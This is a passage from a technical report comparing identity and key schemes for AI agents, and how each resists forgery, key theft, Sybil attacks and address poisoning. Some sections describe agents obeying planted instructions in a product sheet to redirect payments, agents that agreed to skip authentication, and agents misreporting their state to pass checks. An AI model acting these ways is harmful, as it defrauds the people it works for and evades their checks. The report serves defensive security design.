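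Before version 0.2, the registry assigned each agent a string of 16 hexadecimal digits. An assigned identifier, such as Kroehl's example did:moltrust:d34ed796a4dc4698, looks just like one derived from a key. The older identifiers remain valid, so Kroehl forbids verifiers to infer a key from an assigned identifier, since only the DID document connects the two.

The mixture also weakens the derived identifiers. If the purchasing agent hashes the supplier's key and the result doesn't match the supplier's identifier, either somebody has swapped the key or the identifier is an old one that never matched any key. A buyer that wants to keep trading with agents that have old identifiers has to accept mismatches, so it will also accept a swapped key.

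Kroehl proposes two remedies, both still undecided. The first is to put the letter k in front of derived identifiers, so that the example becomes did:moltrust:k21fe31dfa154a261. Buyers would know from the k that the digits come from a key, and would know not to compare them with a key when the k is missing. The registry will not issue identifiers in this form until the company has decided.

The second remedy is to add a field, identifierRule, to the registry's answers to show whether an identifier is derived or assigned. This spares the buyer a calculation but gives much less protection. A dishonest registry, or an intruder in it, could swap the supplier's key and report that the identifier had always been assigned. Neither could remove the k from an identifier that the buyer already has on file. Bagnulo and Arkko put the choice of hash function into the CGA itself for the same reason.

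It would also make sense to lengthen the hash when adding the k. Software that expects exactly 16 digits will have to change anyway to accept a seventeenth character, so a longer fingerprint would cause little additional disruption.

### Proof of possession at registration

Public keys aren't secret, so anyone can send the registry somebody else's. Suppose a fraudster copies the timber supplier's key from an old message and registers it. The registry hashes the key to create the supplier's identifier, but files it under the fraudster's account. The fraudster still can't sign as the supplier, but the supplier finds its identifier taken, and the record shows whatever name and description the fraudster entered.

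Kroehl calls this occupying the identifier of a key one does not hold. From version 0.2 on, the registry must derive an identifier only from a key that the applicant has proved they hold. The draft doesn't specify how to prove this, and its sample registration request contains only a display name, a platform and a public key, with no field for a signature. Developers who copied the sample would leave out the proof.

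The draft may have the same gap elsewhere. An agent can link its did:moltrust identity to an identity in another system and import part of the reputation it earned there. The sample request for this names the other identity but contains no signature from it. Without one, an agent could claim a stranger's good record. Kroehl does require a signature for payment accounts, where the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet has to sign a fresh number before the registry adds the wallet to the agent's document.

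### The forms of did:wba

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is an open-source project that Gaowei Chang started in 2024 to let agents from different companies find and talk to each other. Its DID method, did:wba, builds on did:web. An identifier consists of a domain name and usually a path, and the agent's DID document sits at the corresponding web address. In newer forms of did:wba, the path ends in a thumbprint of a public key.

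The thumbprint covers one particular key, the one that signs the DID document. The tests published with Agent Network Protocol's *anp 0.7.1*, a software library for the protocol, create every form of the identifier:

| Form | Example | What ties the key to the identifier |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | did:wba:example.com:user:alice:e1_… | The thumbprint, and a signature on the whole document |
| k1 | did:wba:example.com:user:alice:k1_… | The thumbprint; a signature on the document is optional |
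| Legacy | did:wba:example.com:user:alice | Only the website |
| Bare domain | did:wba:example.com | Only the website |

The e1 form uses Ed25519 keys and is the default for new identifiers with a path. The k1 form uses keys on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026), a presentation at a W3C event, shows a k1 identifier, cut off at the end of the slide's text, as did:wba:awiki.ai:cgw:k1_HHKBQ60O6fTFJ7DHuXjj5py. The 23 visible characters after "k1_" mix digits with upper-case and lower-case letters. If each can take 62 values, they hold about 137 bits, more than twice the length of a did:moltrust fingerprint, and no outsider could generate a key that matches them.

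When a buyer receives a request from an agent with an e1 identifier, its software makes these checks:

1. It turns the identifier into a web address, such as example.com/user/alice/e1_…/did.json, and fetches the DID document over an encrypted connection.
2. It checks that the document is for the identifier it asked about.
3. It finds the key that signed the document, computes the key's thumbprint and compares it with the end of the identifier.
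4. It checks that the document authorises this key to sign such statements, and verifies the signature over the whole document.
5. It verifies the signature on the request with a key that the document lists for authentication.

Step 3 is the comparison that Duda and colleagues left out of their SID draft. According to its description, the project's main software package, Agent Network Protocol's *AgentConnect*, always makes this comparison for e1 and k1 identifiers. One of the package's tests adds an x to the end of a valid identifier and confirms that the check fails. Another signs an order for a book, changes the item to music and confirms that verification rejects the altered order.

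For k1 identifiers, the software requires step 4 only in a strict mode, so in other cases the document may be unsigned. The thumbprint then verifies only one key, and the buyer must trust the website for the rest of the document, including any additional keys. A website could add its own key beside the genuine one, and a buyer that accepts any listed key would accept requests signed with the added key. Strict mode and the e1 form both prevent this.

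### What the web host can still do

With an e1 identifier, the website's host cannot replace the supplier's key without changing the identifier, and a buyer that has the full identifier on file will notice. The host can still delete the document or refuse to deliver it. Agent Network Protocol's *anp 0.8.4* safely treats a failed download as an error and returns nothing, but the supplier's agent then can't prove its identity to anyone who hasn't kept a copy of the document. The domain is part of the identifier, so a supplier that loses its domain also loses its identifier.

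A host can also deliver an old document. The supplier's signature on it still verifies, so a host could bring back a key that the supplier has since removed. The buyer would notice only if it remembered the newer version or if the supplier had put an expiry date on the old one. Even with an honest host, the supplier may not know whether an update has reached the website. *anp-identity 0.1.0*, a key-management package for the protocol, has a special state for such updates, which it leaves only after it has fetched the published document, verified it and compared it with both the old and the new version.

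The thumbprint also gives no protection when it is left out of the address. Chang's slides give the same agent's address as cgw.awiki.ai, a short name that people can remember. A buyer that starts from the short name has to ask a server which DID belongs to it. A dishonest server could answer with a DID and key of its own, and the thumbprint would match. One slide about logging in to other services shows did:wba:awiki.ai:cgw, without the thumbprint, and the quick-start example for *AgentConnect* also uses an identifier without one, did:wba:example.com:agent.

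An agent's document can name a separate identity that its server uses to sign deliveries to other companies' servers. *Appendix B* of the did:wba specification, which covers compatibility with did:web, recommends that this identity be a bare domain such as did:web:example.com, which has no thumbprint. The signature on the delivery therefore identifies the server. If the supplier's hosting company writes its own oak offer under the supplier's name and sends it this way, the delivery will verify. The buyer can detect this only by requiring a second signature, on the offer itself, from the supplier's own key.

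*Appendix B* also requires implementations to accept ordinary did:web identifiers without checking for a thumbprint. This makes it easier for agents that already use did:web to join, but membership of the network then doesn't show that an agent's key is tied to its name. Buyers have to look for the e1_ or k1_ in each identifier. The appendix recommends the e1 form for new agents that want the stronger protection.

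### did:wba at the W3C

The AI Agent Protocol Community Group at the W3C, a web standards consortium, proposes did:wba for agent identity in its draft specification. Community groups are open to anyone, and their drafts are not W3C standards. Chang co-chairs this group, so its choice of did:wba is not an independent endorsement. As of June 2026, the draft's introduction, design goals and architecture overview were placeholders marked "TODO", and it referred readers to ANP's own specification for the did:wba method.

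The draft's example identifiers, such as did:wba:agent.example.com:alice, have no thumbprint. An agent with an identifier like these would depend entirely on its website, as with did:web.

The draft also has an older way of signing requests. The agent signs a one-time number, the time, its DID and the domain of the service it is calling. The service looks up the agent's key, verifies the signature and can return an access token for later requests. In the draft's example, the token lasts a day. The signature, like the minimum one in Web Bot Auth, does not cover the content of the request, and anyone who copies the token can use it. ANP's software now treats this method as a legacy mode. By default, it signs each request and, where needed, a hash of the content, though its servers still issue tokens.

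### Key rotation

With a CGA or an SID, changing the key changes the identifier. Suppose the supplier replaces key K1 with K2 but wants to keep an identifier that contains the hash of K1. K2 does not match that identifier, and neither would a fraudster's key, so the supplier has to give buyers other evidence that the holder of K1 chose K2.

In did:moltrust, that evidence is the registry's record. The agent sends the registry a request signed with K1. The signed text has four lines:

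- a label that identifies the type and version of the request;
- the agent's DID;
- the current public key, K1;
- the new public key, K2.

The label serves the same purpose as the type tag in Aura's design. Naming K1 prevents a copied request from working later, once K1 is no longer the current key. The registry then marks K1 as revoked, with the date, but keeps it in the document and lists K2 as the new key. The identifier stays the same. Kroehl promises that verifiers will learn of the revocation within 60 seconds.

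A buyer can hash the old key, K1, in the document and check that it matches the identifier, but it has to trust the registry that K1's holder approved K2. A dishonest registry could invent a rotation and list its own key without having to find one with a matching hash. A longer fingerprint wouldn't prevent this, because the identifier stays the same when the key changes. The blockchain doesn't prevent it either, since the draft says that registrations and confirmed violations will be recorded there but does not mention rotations. The registry could largely solve the problem by publishing each signed rotation request in the agent's document, so that buyers could follow the signatures from K1 to K2 themselves.

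Rotation also causes a problem for the proposed identifierRule field. The registry would report an identifier as derived if it can be recomputed from "the key on record", and otherwise as assigned. After a rotation, the key in use no longer produces the identifier. Unless "on record" includes revoked keys, the registry would report an agent that changed its key for good reasons as having an old, arbitrary identifier. The letter k wouldn't have this problem, because it stays in the identifier.

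Theft is the hardest case, because someone who has stolen K1 can sign a rotation request as well as the owner can. The request must also include the agent's API key for the registry, but software often keeps both keys on the same machine. Kroehl tells owners to rotate immediately after a theft, and whoever rotates first gains control of the identifier. If the thief is first, the owner can still ask the registry to deactivate the agent, which stops the thief but also ends the identifier.

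In did:wba, the e1 form ties the identifier only to the key that signs the document. An operator can keep that key offline, list a different key for daily use, and replace the daily key at any time by signing a new document. A thief who breaks into the running agent gets only the daily key. The signing key therefore rarely needs replacing, but a new one has a different thumbprint and so needs a new identifier. The arrangement doesn't help if the signing key leaks.

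### The signed history in did:webs

The did:webs method, from an industry group called the Trust over IP Foundation, handles key rotation without relying on a registry. Version 0.9.18 of the *did:webs Method Specification* starts from did:web's weaknesses: "Websites get hacked. Sysadmins are sometimes malicious. DNS can be hijacked." The method keeps the web address but adds an identifier from KERI, a system in which an agent keeps a signed record of every change to its keys.

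An example is did:webs:w3c-ccg.github.io:user:alice:EKTh4PkRBiNWHQd263Eueu39gWmg7AfIfnEmNy6jinGR. The last part is a hash of at least 256 bits, which puts both an outsider's search and an owner's search for two matching inputs out of reach. The hash covers the first entry in the agent's record. That entry contains the agent's first public key and usually also a hash of the second key, which the agent has already generated but not yet used. ToIP calls this pre-rotation. A change of key works like this:

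1. Before publishing anything, the supplier generates K1 and K2. The first entry contains K1 and the hash of K2, and the hash of the entry becomes the identifier.
2. To change keys, the supplier generates K3. It adds an entry that reveals K2 and contains the hash of K3, and signs the entry with K2.
3. A buyer starts from the first entry, which must match the identifier. It checks that K2 matches the hash in that entry and that the signature is valid, and continues in this way to the latest entry.

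A thief who steals K1 can sign messages as the supplier until the supplier rotates the key. But the thief cannot rotate it, because that takes K2, which the supplier can keep on a different machine. This is the main advantage over did:moltrust, where the stolen key can authorise its own replacement.

The website holds two files, the DID document and the record. The buyer's software downloads both, verifies the record, works out from it what the DID document should contain, and accepts the document only if it matches. If an intruder on the website changes a key in the document, the software rejects the document. The supplier can move to a different host and keep the last part of its identifier, so buyers who know that part can still recognise the supplier. did:wba has no equivalent, because a buyer needs the domain to find the document.

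A host can still deliver an old copy of the record that ends before the latest rotation, and every signature in it will be valid. ToIP writes that this is often detectable. The supplier appoints witnesses, independent parties that check, sign and keep each entry, and buyers can use watchers, which keep copies and look for conflicts. If the only difference between two copies is that one is longer, the shorter one is out of date. If they contradict each other, the buyer must treat both as invalid. This rule also stops a dishonest supplier from showing different customers different keys, as long as somebody compares the copies. But the supplier chooses its own witnesses, so a careful buyer would not rely on them alone.

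To retire an identifier, the owner adds an entry that leaves it with no valid key and keeps publishing both files. ToIP advises against deleting them, because a buyer then couldn't tell a retired agent from one whose website is offline.

This protection depends on the buyer's software. A did:webs identifier also works as a did:web identifier if one removes the s, and software that supports only did:web will read the document, ignore the record and treat the hash at the end as "just a path". ToIP is still asking for more implementations besides the original one. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *The did:webvh DID Method* specifies a similar design with signed updates and makes pre-rotation, witnesses and watchers optional, so a buyer has to check which of them a given agent uses.

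| Method | Does the identifier survive a new key? | Evidence for the new key | Who could pass off a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:moltrust | Yes | The registry's record | The registry |
| did:wba, e1 form | Only if the key that signs the document stays the same | A new document signed with that key | The host, by delivering an old document |
| did:webs | Yes | A signed record that starts from the identifier | The host, by delivering an old record that nobody compares with a newer one |

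### Sybil attacks

None of these methods limits how many identifiers one operator can have, and each identifier passes every check because it has its own key. When one operator uses many identities to pose as many independent parties, security researchers call it a Sybil attack.

Suppose the purchasing agent looks for cheaper oak and finds a new merchant with endorsements from forty other agents. All forty signatures are valid, but one fraudster created the merchant and its endorsers in an afternoon. Similarly, an operator whose agent has cheated customers can escape its bad reputation by abandoning it and returning under a new identifier. Longer fingerprints and better records of key changes don't prevent either scheme, because neither involves impersonation.

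One remedy, proposed by Kroehl, is to require agents to put up a stake for each identity in USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar. The draft gives no amount. At an illustrative $5 each, the forty-one identities would tie up $205. Since the registry returns the stake when an agent retires without unresolved violations, a ring that escapes detection would lose almost nothing. A stake is most useful against operators who need tens of thousands of identities, and does little to deter a fraudster who needs only one convincing merchant to steal a large deposit.

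Blockchain fees have a similar effect. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that creating a common type of programmable account on Ethereum costs about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. Honest operators pay the same fee, so raising it very far would drive them away too.

Kroehl's registry also looks for groups of agents that endorse each other, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members two sets share divided by the number of distinct members across both. If one merchant has 10 endorsers, another has 12 and they share 9, the similarity is 9 divided by 13, or about 0.69. If they shared only one, it would be 1 divided by 21, or about 0.05. High scores suggest that the same party is behind the endorsements. But two honest timber merchants in the same town may well share most of their customers, and a fraudster who knows about the test can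 give each fake merchant its own set of endorsers. The draft doesn't state what score counts as suspicious or report any trial of the method.

Reputation from other systems raises the same problem, because a fraudster could build it up wherever that is easiest. Kroehl limits the gain by counting imported scores at 30 percent of their value and halving that amount every 45 days. A score of 80 would add 24 points at first, 12 after 45 days, and 6 after 90 days.

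Another proposal is to use public registries on Ethereum. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a draft standard with separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and the validation of their work, and ERC-8126, which gives each agent a risk score between 0 and 100. A reputation registry helps only if the agents that write in it are independent, and a Sybil attack fakes that independence. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the thirteen Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status.

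The did:wba and did:webs identifiers contain a domain, so a buyer can also judge the domain instead of the individual agent. Forty endorsements from agents at one domain could then count as one, and a fraudster who wanted forty would have to pay for forty domains every year. However, platforms such as awiki.ai can host agents for many unrelated people, and one dishonest user would damage the standing of all the others.

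The most direct remedy is to hold the person or company behind the agents responsible. Kroehl's draft gives this party, called the principal, its own DID. The registry records violations against both the agent and the principal, and flags any new agent that a principal with confirmed violations registers. Registering a new agent therefore doesn't clear the principal's record, as long as the principal keeps the same identity. But a principal's DID may be as easy to replace as an agent's, and Kroehl leaves the link between a DID and a real person outside the protocol. The rule will therefore work only where an outside source, such as a company register or a bank that has checked its customer's papers, ties the principal to someone who can't easily take a new identity.

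## Whole public keys as identifiers, and what a key proves about a running agent

An RSA key is too long for most addresses, but an Ed25519 public key has 256 bits, the same as a SHA-256 hash. Hashing such a key to full length saves no space, so a designer can put the key itself into the identifier. In *AIP*, Sunil Prakash does this for short-lived agents as part of the Agent Identity Protocol. Prakash (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, also proposed the protocol as an individual IETF draft, which carries the date 27 March 2026 and expired on 28 September. Prakash has written a second version. (Another draft at the IETF, also titled *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, describes a separate design that uses decentralized identifiers.)

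### Names with and without a key

An organisation that runs an agent for months gives it an aip:web identifier, such as aip:web:jamjet.dev/agents/research-analyst. Callers convert this into a web address and download the agent's identity document, which lists its public keys, their start and end dates, and the protocols the agent supports. The identifier contains no key, so the organisation can change keys without changing the identifier.

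An agent that exists for one task gets an aip:key identifier, which consists of the text aip:key:ed25519: followed by the public key, written in about 48 characters. Such agents are usually sub-agents that an orchestrating agent starts when it divides a job into parts. Publishing a document for each of these short-lived agents would be a lot of work, and a server doesn't need one because it can read the key from the identifier and verify signatures at once.

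| Threat | aip:web | aip:key |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider finds another key that fits the name | The name contains no key, so the document decides | The outsider would have to compute the private key |
| The owner prepares two keys for one name | The owner can list several keys openly | Impossible, since a different key makes a different name |
| An intruder on the web host or DNS swaps the key | Possible | Nothing to swap |
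| The host withholds the document or delivers an old one | Possible | Nothing to fetch |
| A thief copies the private key | The thief can sign until callers see a new document | The thief can sign until every permit that names the key expires |
| A stranger presents its own valid identifier | Possible | Possible |

Computing an Ed25519 private key from the public one takes about 2^126 steps by the best known method, so a million of the machines assumed earlier would need more than 10^15 years. An aip:key identifier also includes the signature method, which rules out a downgrade attack. A permit that identifies an agent this way contains the agent's full key.

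Using the whole public key as an identifier works only because Ed25519 keys are short. The smallest public key for the quantum-resistant ML-DSA is 1,312 bytes long and would take about 1,800 characters to write out. Prakash supports only Ed25519 and leaves other methods to a later version, which would probably have to return to fingerprints.

In aip:web, an agent signs its own identity document, and Prakash argues that this signature exposes a forged document even if an intruder controls the web host. The signature does expose edits that leave the key unchanged, but the intruder can also replace the key and sign the forged document with the new one. A caller that has never seen the old key will accept both. Callers that stored the agent's key after first contact would notice the change but, as with Web Bot Auth, could mistake it for an ordinary key rotation.

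### One delegation, message by message

Agents in AIP carry a token, a signed permit similar to the Capability in the SID draft, to which each agent appends a block when it passes work on. A new block may narrow the authority in the previous ones but never widen it. In the example in *AIP*, a person wants research on climate policy:

1. The research agent's operator publishes its identity document under jamjet.dev.
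2. The person's system creates the token. It allows the search and email tools, a budget of 500 cents and at most three delegations, expires after 30 minutes, and carries the system's signature.
3. The orchestrating agent appends a block that names itself and the research agent. It removes the email tool, cuts the budget to 100 cents, states the purpose as "research query: climate policy trends", and signs.
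4. The research agent sends a request to a search server with the whole token attached.
5. The server fetches the public key of the person's system, verifies the signatures on both blocks, and checks the tool, the number of delegations and the expiry time. It then returns the search results.
6. The research agent appends a final block with a hash of the result and the cost, 3 cents.

In another example, the research agent passes the search on to a sub-agent. The research agent generates a key pair, builds an aip:key identifier for the sub-agent from the public key, and appends a block that allows only searching, with a budget of 10 cents. The sub-agent signs the final block, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key in the sub-agent's identifier.

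The parent generated that key, so it can also sign as the sub-agent. If a report signed with that key turns out to be false, the signature doesn't show which of them wrote it. The same problem arises when a hosting company generates its customers' keys. The sub-agent could avoid this by generating its own key pair and giving the parent only the public half.

Step 5 has a more serious gap. The server verifies that the orchestrating agent delegated to the research agent, but the research agent signs nothing when it calls, so anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires. Prakash acknowledges this and relies on encrypted connections and token lifetimes under an hour. Having the caller sign each request would be better protection, and with aip:key the server would already have the key to verify the signature.

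The budget is also a weak limit, because it caps only what one token authorises and the server doesn't add up the spending. An orchestrating agent with 500 cents could give ten sub-agents 500 cents each without breaking any rule that a server checks. Prakash leaves the total to the software that runs the agents.

### Measurements and attack tests

Prakash ran all the tests on a single computer with an Apple M3 Max. Verifying a single-delegation token took 0.049 milliseconds in the Rust version and 0.189 in the Python version. With five delegations, a Python token had grown from 444 to 2,196 bytes and took 0.447 milliseconds to verify. A tool call over a local web connection took 0.301 milliseconds without authentication and between 0.48 and 0.53 with it. In ten runs of a complete delegation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, the protocol accounted for 2.35 of 2,749 milliseconds,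 or 0.086 percent.

The signatures take almost no time compared with the language model. But these times don't include downloading an identity document from a distant host, which usually takes tens of milliseconds. That is longer than the total time Prakash measured for the protocol, though a server can keep a copy of the document for the next call.

Prakash also tried six attacks 100 times each against AIP, ordinary signed tokens and a system without signatures. AIP blocked all 600 attempts, the ordinary tokens blocked 400, and the unsigned system blocked none. AIP and the ordinary tokens both stopped an agent from using a tool outside its permit and rejected tokens that were expired, altered or signed with the wrong key. Only AIP stopped an agent from delegating too many times or leaving the purpose blank.

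The comparison makes AIP look better than the evidence justifies. Ordinary tokens have no field for the number of delegations or the purpose, so they could not have enforced either rule. The test for a blank purpose is weak evidence about dishonest agents, which can write a false one. Repeating a fixed check 100 times adds little evidence beyond the first run.

Prakash did not test the protocol against a stolen private key, an intruder on the web host, a token replayed before it expires, colluding sub-agents, or an agent that follows planted instructions. Prakash includes most of these in the paper's threat model and concedes that the protocol prevents them only partly or not at all. The protocol has also not run with real users or across data centres, and Prakash lists a comparison with OAuth 2.1 as a next step.

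### A hash of the key, the domain and the time

Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the hash but put more into it:

agent_id = SHA-256(public key || provider's domain || timestamp)

The identifier keeps all 256 bits of the hash, enough to make both collisions and second preimages infeasible to find. It goes into an identity block added to the A2A agent card. A caller fetches the card from the provider's domain, recomputes the hash, and verifies a signature over the identifier and the agent's list of skills.

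If a fraudster copies the supplier's public key to another domain, the identifier changes. But they can also hash their own key with the supplier's domain, so the caller has to fetch the card from that domain instead of accepting one that arrives with a message. As with an SID, callers notice an intruder's key on that domain only if they have already stored the identifier. The timestamp makes identifiers unique, but the provider picks it, so it doesn't prove when the agent was created.

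The signature on the card doesn't cover the address where callers send their requests, so someone who alters the card can redirect those requests to another host and the signature will still verify. The AG2 documentation describes this danger. A2A's optional card signature would catch the change.

The examples are also unclear. A caller needs the timestamp to recompute the hash, but the card has no field for it. The timestamp is available in the printed identifiers only because they show the three inputs where the finished hash should be. In the card for an agent that starts security audits, the value in the key's place begins 2A39, but the public key further down begins 0EF4 in the same notation. If the first value is a hash of the key, the description omits that step.

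The identifier's main purpose is to connect an agent to a record of its actions. The agent signs an entry for each action and sends it to a log that stores entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that allows a short proof that an entry is present. In a log of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. In the worked example, a cloud company applies for a US government security approval. Five agents collect evidence, scan for weaknesses and write documents, and people sign six approvals. Each entry refers to the one before it, so an auditor can check that a person approved the scope before any agent began.

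To verify an old entry, the auditor fetches the agent's card and recomputes its identifier. Once the agent changes its key, its current card no longer matches the entry, so someone has to archive the old cards. Malkapuram and colleagues describe a design and report no measurements or attack tests.

### Forged identity and forged state

A caller that has verified a key knows little about the software that holds it. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of forgery. In identity forgery, an attacker claims to be another agent. In state forgery, an agent with a genuine identity misreports its current state, such as its workload, the tools it can use or what it remembers of a conversation. For example, a timber supplier's real sales agent might promise delivery dates even though it lost its connection to the warehouse an hour ago.

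Each agent has a decentralized identifier on the Ethereum blockchain and two key pairs to guard against identity forgery. One pair controls the identity record, and the other is for everyday signing. Independent issuers test the agent and sign credentials that state its language model, tools and benchmark scores. To check the model, an issuer sends a new prompt and looks in the answer for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model puts into its text. When two agents meet, one sends its credentials with proof that it holds the private key. The verifying agent looks up the public key and checks that the credentials are current, name the sender and come from issuers it trusts.

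The verifier makes two further checks to guard against state forgery. It sends the agent a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a new text, looking up the date and computing the text's hash with named tools. It also asks the agent for a signed hash of the conversation so far and compares that with a hash of its own record, which shows whether the agent has lost part of the exchange.

Xu and colleagues measured how long this takes, using Alibaba's Qwen language models and an Ethereum test network. Registering an identity took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices on the main network. A full check took about 13.5 seconds, with roughly 6.5 spent looking up identities on the blockchain and about as long on the small task. The time stayed about the same as they increased the number of pairs from 1 to 50. This delay is acceptable before a purchase of forty cubic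 metres of oak but too long to repeat before every call to a search tool.

Xu and colleagues give a proof that no feasible attacker can pass either kind of check dishonestly, but it depends on a narrow definition of state. An agent counts as ready if it answers the task correctly and in time, so an agent without the required tools could forward the task to another agent that has them and sign the answer. Similarly, an agent could compute the hash of the conversation from a stored transcript that its language model never reads. An agent that has taken in hostile instructions would also pass both checks, since it still has the right tools and remembers the same conversation. Their experiments measured speed and included no attacks.

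### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. Suppose the purchasing agent opens a product sheet that contains a hidden instruction to pay all deposits into a different account. The agent obeys and signs the payment with its own key. The bank verifies the signature, finds that the agent may make payments, and transfers the money. A longer fingerprint or a whole key in the agent's identifier would not have prevented this, because nobody forged a signature or stole a key.

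Otsuka and colleagues explain why agents are especially exposed. Standards such as OAuth confirm that a token is valid and covers the requested action, but not that the request reflects what the agent's owner wants. An agent that has logged in to an MCP server can typically use every tool there without a separate check for each. Tools may also run with the server's permissions, so a harmless-looking request can lead to an action that the agent's owner has no right to take.

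Xia and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents used decentralized identifiers to authenticate each other, but occasionally agreed to skip authentication. Ordinary program code should therefore make these checks and stop if they fail, whatever the model writes.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, also propose keeping keys and credentials out of the model's reach. A separate program, the wallet, holds them and signs on the agent's behalf, so a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal a key. The instruction could still make the model request a signature, so the wallet applies its own rules about what it will sign.

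Narrow permits limit the remaining damage, as the Capability does in the SID draft. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas allows a flight agent to reserve seats worth up to $1,500, but not to pay for them. Once the traveller approves the plan, Atlas withdraws that permit and issues one for the exact amount. A flight agent that obeyed a planted instruction before that approval could reserve the wrong seats but could not spend anything. The furniture maker could likewise allow its agent to pay only the bank accounts already on file and require a person to approve any new one. Subramanian and Sengupta describe their scheme as a proposal and have not reported any tests of it.

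### Stolen keys

With an aip:key identifier, servers can't distinguish the agent from anyone else who has its private key. The owner can't replace the key without abandoning the name, so protection has to come from permits that expire quickly. Subramanian and Sengupta explain that if a server can verify a permit entirely on its own, the owner has almost no way to withdraw it early, but if the server has to check with an online service that the permit is still valid, every transaction takes longer. They suggest either permits that last about five minutes and need regular renewal, or servers that check every earlier permit in the chain. With the second option, the traveller can stop all the agents at once by revoking the permit given to Atlas.

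A thief might also use the stolen key with an altered program. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the identifier therefore also depends on the agent's code. With each result, the agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program produced it. Such a proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A thief who runs altered code can sign the result but can't produce a valid proof. Each proof builds on the previous one, so the thief can't skip a step such as authorising a payment. But the thief could still run the genuine program and feed it false information.

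### Copied agents

Copies of an agent that share its key all produce valid signatures. If two copies of the furniture maker's agent each order forty cubic metres of oak, the supplier receives two validly signed orders and can't tell whether the second is a mistake. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an operator could run hundreds of copies under one identity to cast extra votes or inflate participation in a reputation system. Giving each copy its own aip:key identifier would distinguish an honest operator's copies, but a dishonest operator could still run several copies under one identifier or create many identities for a Sybil attack.

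Secure hardware can tie a key to one protected area of one machine and confirm which code runs there. Otsuka and colleagues say this makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, because an operator can set up the same protected program on several machines. The hardware also doesn't detect a confused deputy, because it runs whatever program it received, including one that follows a planted instruction.

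### Deriving a network's weights from the key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, ties the key directly to the neural network that makes an agent's decisions. A network's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and here the private key determines all of them:

1. The agent's software expands the private key into 416 weights with HKDF, a function that turns a short secret into a long series of random-looking bytes.
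2. It publishes the public key, a hash of the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the same private key. A program on the Solana blockchain records the key and the hash.
3. At each step, the network computes a new internal state from its previous state and an input. The software proves that it used the recorded weights and started from the last recorded state, and signs the new state.
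4. The Solana program verifies the proof and the signature, compares the weights' hash with its record, and stores a hash of the new state.

The signature alone keeps out anyone without the private key. The check on the weights guards against the agent's own operator, who has the key and could otherwise replace the network while keeping its name. This is the only design in this section in which the key determines how the network computes.

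On Solana's public test network, one agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days. Its software restarted twice, and the chain rejected none of its steps. Producing a proof took about 39 seconds per step on a high-end graphics card. The Solana program rejected Suzuki's attempts to replay an old proof, sign with the wrong key or over the wrong message, leave out the signature, and swap the weights. When two valid updates arrived at once, it accepted only one. In a simulation of 500 pairs of agents with different keys, the two agents in every pair behaved measurably differently, while two copies with the same key behaved identically. Suzuki ran all the attacks and held the agents' keys, so the tests show that the checks work as written but don't show whether they would stop an outside attacker.

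A copied agent with the same key can't build a second history in the same Solana program, because each step has to continue from the last recorded one. But the program can't distinguish the original from the copy, and an operator can register the same key in another program and start a separate history there. Anyone who steals the private key gains control of everything, and the protocol offers no way to move the identity to a new key. The operator's computer also stores the private key without special protection.

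Scaling this up to the language models that run most agents looks impractical. A model with seven billion weights is about 17 million times the size of Suzuki's network, and Suzuki expects the work needed for the proofs to grow almost in proportion to the computation once the network is large. Training is an even bigger obstacle. A language model gets its abilities from having its weights adjusted, but the weights in Suzuki's network are random numbers that must stay as the key produced them. An operator could generate many keys and keep the one whose network behaves best, but could not train that network. Suzuki's extension that periodically changes the weights also derives the new ones from the key and doesn't train the network.

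The binding also doesn't make an agent's behaviour safe. In the basic version, the operator chooses the network's inputs, so a genuine network can respond to invented events. Suzuki also describes how users of Spore.fun, a project with autonomous agents on a blockchain, repeated a phrase to an agent until it began to echo them. Recording a hash of the network's state prevents anyone from overwriting its memory directly, but valid inputs can still change that memory in harmful ways.

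For agents that use a language model, Suzuki suggests signing a continuous record of prompts and memories instead of deriving the weights from the key. The operator could then replace the model without changing the agent's identity. A customer could verify that the record was unbroken, but the next answer might come from a model the customer had never dealt with.

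## Impersonation by look-alike addresses and copied names

An Ethereum address contains a 160-bit key fingerprint, so nobody can find a second key that fits an address already in use. People still send large sums to look-alike addresses because they compare only a few characters before paying. AI agents can make the same mistake. They also deal with people and other agents through display names and labels, which contain no fingerprint to compare. A fraudster can exploit either weakness without forging a signature or stealing a key.

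### How address poisoning works

Wallet programs write the fingerprint in an Ethereum address as 40 hexadecimal digits. Most people can't remember such a string, so they copy it, often from the list of their past transactions. Software also shortens addresses on screen. Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, report that most wallets used to show only three to five characters at each end, and that websites for looking up transactions showed six or seven.

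Suppose the furniture maker pays its timber supplier in a digital currency. The payment is public. A fraudster who sees it generates key pairs until one produces an address with the same first and last characters as the supplier's. The fraudster then places this look-alike in the furniture maker's transaction list in one of three ways:

- **Tiny transfer.** The fraudster sends the furniture maker a small amount, usually less than $3.
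- **Zero-value transfer.** Popular token programs let anyone record a transfer of zero from somebody else's account. The list then shows the furniture maker paying the look-alike address.
- **Counterfeit token.** The fraudster creates a worthless token with a name such as USDTT, which resembles the dollar-linked USDT, and records a transfer of the same amount that the furniture maker really paid.

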